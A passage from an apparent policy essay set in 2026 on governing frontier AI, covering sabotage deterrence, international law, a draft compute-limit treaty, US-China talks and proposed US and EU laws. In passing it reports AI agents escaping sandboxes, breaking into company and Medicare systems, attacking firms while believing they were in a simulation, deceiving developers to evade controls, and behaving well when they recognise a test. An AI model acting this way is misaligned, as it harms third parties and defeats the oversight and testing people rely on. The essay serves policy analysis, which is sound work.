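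Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines. A frontier project needs huge data centers and many employees, which are hard to keep secret. They see the full automation of AI research as the development that rivals should watch for.

The reply is fair about large projects, but the events of 2026 have made that red line seem less clear. METR estimates that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that automation comes gradually and that a rival could not identify the day it began. Even with the company's help, METR was unsure how to interpret the evidence, and OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agent had done in Australia. Foreign spies would have to do better than both from outside, although a project's size is much easier to see than what its models are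 doing.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, even though Hendrycks and colleagues describe that threat as the default. This is only weak evidence against their view, since either government may be sabotaging secretly or may think the danger is still some way off.

### Whether sabotage would be lawful

Spying, the first step on the escalation ladder, carries little legal risk. Corrupting a training run without physical damage might violate sovereignty, depending on which view of sovereignty is right. Malware that wrecks cooling equipment is more likely to count as a use of force. The Tallinn Manual classifies Stuxnet as a use of force, and some of the manual's experts considered Stuxnet an armed attack. Bombing an American data center would plainly be an armed attack, so the United States could lawfully respond with force,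 which is the escalation that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Announcing the escalation ladder is also a problem, because the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. The ICJ has said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that published its readiness to bomb data centers, as the theory recommends, might break the law before using any force.

None of the usual legal justifications for stopping another state from building superintelligence fits well. Countermeasures must be peaceful and respond to an earlier violation of international law, but building superintelligence doesn't currently violate it. The Security Council can authorize force without an armed attack, but the United States and China could each veto this.

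A state can also plead necessity if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. This plea fits best, since it requires no wrongdoing by the other side. The ICJ accepted in 1997 that a peril can be imminent even if it is far off, but only if it is certain and inevitable, and experts are far from agreeing that superintelligence would be catastrophic. A state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, which would weaken the plea of a country with its own frontier AI program. The plea never excuses aggression, so at most it might cover the milder kinds of sabotage.

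### A treaty against superintelligence

A treaty could remove some of these legal difficulties by making the dangerous projects unlawful. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025). The draft turns Barnett's plan for limiting computation into fifteen articles.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, which is slightly less than developers used for leading open models in 2025. A run between 10^22 and that limit needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. Developers may keep running older models trained above the limit, but may retrain them only modestly.

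Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The limit would leave hobbyists alone and make a secret frontier project on unmonitored chips very slow.

Limits on computing would not stay effective without limits on research, because algorithms keep improving. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and they would allow work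 on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

To verify compliance, inspectors would follow chips from the factory, watch data centers and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it accurately. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad.

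Surprise inspections are the treaty's weak point. They need the consent of its governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so each could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's model, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's own council votes to stop it. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious but would not reveal what was at the site. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own spies as well.

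Enforcement of the treaty would begin with a complaint, and the accused state would have to explain itself within five days. Sanctions would come next. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the offending state's project, whether or not that state had joined the treaty. The attacking member would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

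The drafters base this power on the right of self-defense, which they say may require pre-emptive action. Most states read the UN Charter more narrowly. Among its members, the treaty would make illicit training a violation that justified peaceful countermeasures. Members might also consent in advance to the use of force against themselves, although lawyers dispute whether such consent is valid. A treaty can't take away the rights of countries that never joined it, so this one would not make bombing a data center in those countries any more lawful.

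### Whether states would join and comply

Before the draft appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues had objected that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid. They called a treaty without verification toothless and expected states to abandon one that had no force behind it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history.

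Scher and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the problem of cheating, because data centers are harder to hide than germs. They think spies could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft also includes the inspections and the threat of force that Hendrycks and colleagues find missing in other proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and shared off-switches, so the two plans would use many of the same mechanisms. They differ mainly in whether states agree on a prohibition first.

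Scher and colleagues are less able to explain why states would join an agreement, and they concede that the political will does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American president would therefore need a firm commitment from China before pausing, and China would need one from the United States.

The draft may also be out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which is more intrusive and much harder. If METR is right about Anthropic, that automation has begun.

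### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it warned that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the field. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison soon reported 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

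The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the statement easy to sign. The statement is still useful evidence, because they see the research from inside and many of them would lose money in a slowdown. They also said that companies can't solve the problem themselves because no lab can risk stopping alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. The tools they asked for would presumably include ways of checking that a rival had slowed down, which both the draft treaty and the sabotage theory need. A government could pay for research on such checks without deciding whether it would ever agree to a pause.

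### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. He and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also work on keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, as reported in Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This goal is the easiest to agree on, because neither country gains if a terrorist gets AI help with a pathogen.

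Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A 1971 US-Soviet agreement was more precise, requiring each side to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

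Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. For now, the American government is probably at least as large an obstacle to a treaty as the Chinese one.

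The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days later neither side had explained how this would work. The promise concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country builds. It is probably not legally binding. The ICJ has held a state to its leaders' public statements, but only where they meant to accept an obligation, and a minister's summary on television is weak evidence of such an intention.

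The incident channel could have more legal effect than either government seems to have intended, because a state's duty to prevent harm depends on what it knows. If China used the channel to report that an American company's agents were inside a Chinese hospital network, the US government could no longer say it didn't know.

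## What new law and institutions would have to supply

If China reported that American AI agents were loose in a Chinese hospital network, officials in Washington would have no clear power to stop them. They could ask the company to shut the agents down, or send it another export letter, which a court might overturn if someone sued. California and the European Union already have laws for frontier models, and Americans proposed several stronger ones in the second half of 2026.

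### The texts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

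The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the main terms. Developers would have to describe their models in public "model cards", manage and keep reassessing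 catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits, and report incidents, but none of the listed terms would let an official stop a model. The duties would vary by the developer's size.

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own confidential bill until Politico published it on October 16. About six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development as a whole. Rasser proposes a federal agency that would review the security of frontier models.

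### Reporting incidents

The least intrusive measure is a duty to tell the government when something goes wrong. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach, so OpenAI may not have had to report either one. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and California might argue that this clause applied to the agents that escaped their sandbox.

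The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, is broader. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Under a seven-day limit, OpenAI would have disclosed the Medicare breach about three weeks sooner. But the report would have gone to the US government, not the Australian government, so the law should also require developers to warn the victim.

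A duty to report puts little burden on companies and needs hardly any appeal process, because a report doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. The law would have to keep some details secret, such as unfixed flaws. The main difficulty is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. That seems right. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of their break-ins only because they still had logs to search, so a duty to keep such logs may be as useful as the duty to report.

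### Testing and access

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to give the government a model to test. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Testing for all four would also fix a flaw in the order, which selects models for testing based only on their hacking ability.

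Mandatory testing can achieve little if the testing agency is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which developers must submit every frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release. The center can't block a release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so the requirement depends on the center having enough staff to finish on time. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier companies to cover, government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors.

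Congress has taken a small step on capacity. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the federal AI security center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could now eliminate the center through a reorganization.

Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors station examiners in large banks. METR has begun doing this at Anthropic, but the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. A statute could require the company to show the redacted evidence to a regulator while keeping it from competitors.

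A company should be able to ask a judge to narrow a demand for its weights or trade secrets. The public cost is mostly salaries, and companies would lose some time before each release. Tests can also mislead, which is a stronger objection than the expense or delay. Some of Anthropic's models attacked real companies while apparently believing that they were in a simulation, and a model could just as easily behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. A company whose model passed would still advertise that the government had checked it.

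### Risk assessment

A test measures what a model can do, while a risk assessment has to judge what could go wrong despite the company's safeguards. Amodei would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before release. This change is important because the research model that helped attack Hugging Face was never meant for release. The EU act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. SB 53 does better by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But it mainly holds a company to the plan the company wrote for itself, so a company can comply easily by writing a vague one.

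Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill would have outsiders check AI companies' work. The FRONTIER Act sets requirements for these evaluators, whereas Anthropic's bill lets them certify themselves (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

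The restriction on fees doesn't solve the problem, because a strict evaluator could still lose next year's contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before 2008, because the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by having Commerce accredit the evaluators and assign them to companies. A developer that disputed an evaluator's finding could appeal to Commerce.

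Some officials dispute that there is anything to assess. A 2025 draft order by President Trump's staff, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, said SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The break-ins of 2026 make that claim harder to defend, although none of them came near a catastrophe.

### An emergency power over a model

Officials can learn about a danger from reports, tests and assessments, but these don't give them the power to take a model offline. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's bill would let the government do that only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's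 control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce, which would then have to convince a federal judge.

Safety advocates disliked the bill, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the bill doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model online.

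This last complaint is a little overstated, because a judge would reach that step only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Independent review by a judge also seems reasonable after the way Commerce treated Anthropic in June. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. A model that is getting better at deceiving its developers may not threaten anyone this week, and by the time it does, a court order may no longer work. Hashim adds that Commerce could never update the standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

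Rasser wants a permanent agency with its own emergency authority, adequate resources and remedies proportionate to the danger. In June the government's only options were to do nothing or to impose a license requirement that took the models offline everywhere. An agency with better options might have ordered Anthropic to add a filter, turn off one feature or restrict access to verified customers.

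A company must also be able to carry out an order, so an order would work best alongside the shutdown ability that the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

Any such law should require the government to share its evidence with the developer and a judge, and should give each order an automatic end date. Both safeguards were missing in June. They would limit the damage from a mistaken order, but would do little about an official who merely threatens to shut down a product.

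### Licensing

With an emergency power, the government must show that a model is dangerous, whereas with licensing, the developer must show in advance that the model is safe enough.

None of the American texts explicitly requires developers to hold a license, but Amodei's comes close. Under it, the government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It could also hold back models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls these powers together "something close to a license to train".

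"Unacceptable risk" is too vague to be a legal standard, since an agency could defend almost any decision with it. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. At a minimum, the process would require published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court.

The law would also have to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer may go ahead, an understaffed agency can't stop much. If the developer has to keep waiting, a Congress that neglects the agency's budget could halt the industry by accident. Making the developer wait would be safer for the few models that could do irreversible harm, and letting it go ahead would be better for the rest.

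Licensing delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. It also favors companies that can afford large compliance departments, so critics suspect the motives of any big developer that asks for it.

### Blocking or slowing training

A regulator that blocks a training run has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator could set conditions on security and monitoring before the run, then test intermediate versions of the model during training.

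In September Amodei suggested that governments could slow frontier AI development by capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or by using capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers caps and doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgment calls, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. A cap treats careful and careless companies alike, but inspectors can at least measure computing power.

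The speed limit in Amodei's outline is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland, whose group publishes forecasts of AI progress, estimated that applying the wait to every small improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

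The proposed wording may achieve less than that, since it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was significant.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, while keeping up the 14-day wait would push them back by two to four weeks.

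Foreign competition is the hardest problem for any of these limits. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic law can't be enough. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has agreed on what "pacing" would mean or how to enforce it, and warns that policymakers may choose a flawed version later if experts don't work this out now.

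### How the texts compare

| Text | Who may act | On what finding | How fast | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, June 2026 | Commerce Department | A security concern that it did not explain | At once | Nobody, as it turned out |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A developer broke the law or its own published plan | After the violation | State courts, with penalties up to $1 million per violation |
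| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" to require fixes; "necessary and appropriate" to withdraw a model | After at least ten working days for a reply, or at once if urgent | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluators | Catastrophic risk in a company's models or practices | Through audits and incident reports | No power to stop a model in the published summary |
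| Anthropic's bill | Commerce, through a federal court | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | When the judge rules | The judge, without deference |
| Amodei's outline | A government agency | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Before training, internal use or release | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Rasser's proposal | A new review agency | A security problem the agency has evaluated | Through emergency remedies | Presumably the courts, as with other agencies |

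The EU sets a stricter standard for requiring a developer to reduce a risk than for demanding that it withdraw a model. The Commission can require risk reduction only after an evaluation raises serious concern, but it can demand withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

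### The June dispute under two of these texts

Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge before shutting down Fable and Mythos. Amazon's report would still have reached Commerce on about June 11 or 12. But instead of a letter on Friday afternoon, Secretary Lutnick's lawyers would have had to write a petition showing that Fable posed an imminent risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Anthropic would have answered that even its small, cheap Haiku model could write the same exploit. Unless Commerce had much better evidence than it ever published, the judge would probably have denied the petition, and Fable would have stayed online.

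That would have been a good result if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. But if David Sacks was right that it could yield a working cyberweapon, the public would have kept access to the weapon during the litigation. A judge might have issued a temporary order within a day or two, but only after Commerce had made a persuasive case.

Lutnick might also have ignored the new procedure. Commerce could argue that an export letter only requires a license for foreign users and so doesn't "block" a model, even though Anthropic had to shut the model down to comply. Any new emergency law would need to bar officials from using export controls to avoid it.

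The Commission's enforcement powers began seven weeks too late for the June dispute. If they had already applied, Amazon could have taken its findings to Brussels, and the Commission could have demanded documents and run its own tests of Fable, including through access to the source code. In an ordinary case, it would then have had to give Anthropic at least ten working days to respond. If it had written to Anthropic on Friday, June 12, that period would have ended on June 26, the day Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos again. By then, Anthropic might have finished its new filter without any shutdown.

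If the Commission considered the case urgent, it could act first and hear Anthropic promptly afterwards. The result might look like what happened in June, except that the Commission would have to give Anthropic reasons and a hearing, and Anthropic could go to court. The Commission also wouldn't have to pretend that the danger came from foreigners. The EU process handles this case better than Anthropic's bill because it allows for both a false alarm and a real emergency. However, the Commission could protect only European users, and it would need enough technical staff to tell a false alarm from a real emergency.

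### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, used the term for Amodei's November plan. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval system. He has also argued that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

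Anthropic has given critics some reason for suspicion. Its own bill would have let companies hire lenient auditors and would have overridden stricter state laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would therefore benefit Anthropic. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

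But the November outline would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, an odd request if the aim is only to hinder competitors. The texts also mostly spare small companies. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. The capture argument is strongest against a licensing system whose rules the leading companies help write, and weak against a duty to report break-ins.

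Companies can slow down alone, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. But that wait is a fraction of what Amodei thinks the law should require, which suggests that a company will do little while its rivals keep going. The Hugging Face case exposed gaps in liability, which also can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that neither is enough alone.

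Rasser makes the same charge against the current system. In June the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's product, which Rasser considers a plain case of capture. An agency with its own testers would be harder, though not impossible, to use in this way. The risk would depend largely on who appoints the agency's head and whether the president can fire that person at will.

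### Washington or the states

Several of these bills would also prevent states from making their own rules, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. Among other changes, according to the website TensorFeed, the act would have replaced SB 53's penalties with risk plans checked against voluntary standards and a reporting duty with unspecified penalties.

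The FRONTIER Act would likewise displace state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not those on child safety. Anthropic's bill would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

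Anthropic's position is unclear. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that Anthropic's bill was supposed to implement, said that preemption should be "surgical". By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could build on.

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must control AI because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The argument is persuasive for the most intrusive powers. A state regulator usually can't see classified intelligence or negotiate with Beijing, and a state judge who halted a training run might disrupt military work without knowing it.

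The best argument for relying on the states is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, adds that each state law strengthens safety advocates' position in negotiations over a federal one. State laws can conflict, but filing several different reporting forms is a modest burden for companies of this size.

Each side could be right about different measures. States can handle reporting and risk assessment well enough, while powers to block training or shut down a model belong with the federal government. Congress could then override a state duty only after a federal duty at least as strong took effect. Under that rule, a federal law weaker than SB 53 would not override it.

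Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. President Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### If superintelligence is far off

Reporting duties, logs, mandatory tests and accredited auditors would be worth having even if AI stopped improving now, because they would have been useful with the models that already existed in 2026. An emergency power with an end date would also be worth having, since the government has already shown that it will use a worse emergency power.

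The case for licensing depends more on whether a model can help a small group cause an epidemic than on whether it is superintelligent. If a model can provide that help, it makes sense to check it before release. If such help remains ineffective in a real laboratory, testing and emergency powers may be enough without licensing.

The case for waiting periods and powers to block training depends mostly on AI soon automating its own development. Otherwise, these measures will delay useful products for little benefit. But if Congress waits for that automation to happen before it acts, it may be too late. Some forecasters expect full automation of AI research in 2027, and the FRONTIER Act has been in the House since July without becoming law.

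Congress could pass the stronger powers now but have them take effect only if an agency finds that AI has sped up a company's research by a set amount. Legislators wouldn't have to agree on a forecast, and companies would know the conditions in advance. But the threshold would be hard to choose. If it were set at double the earlier pace, for example, METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has already reached it or is still some way short.
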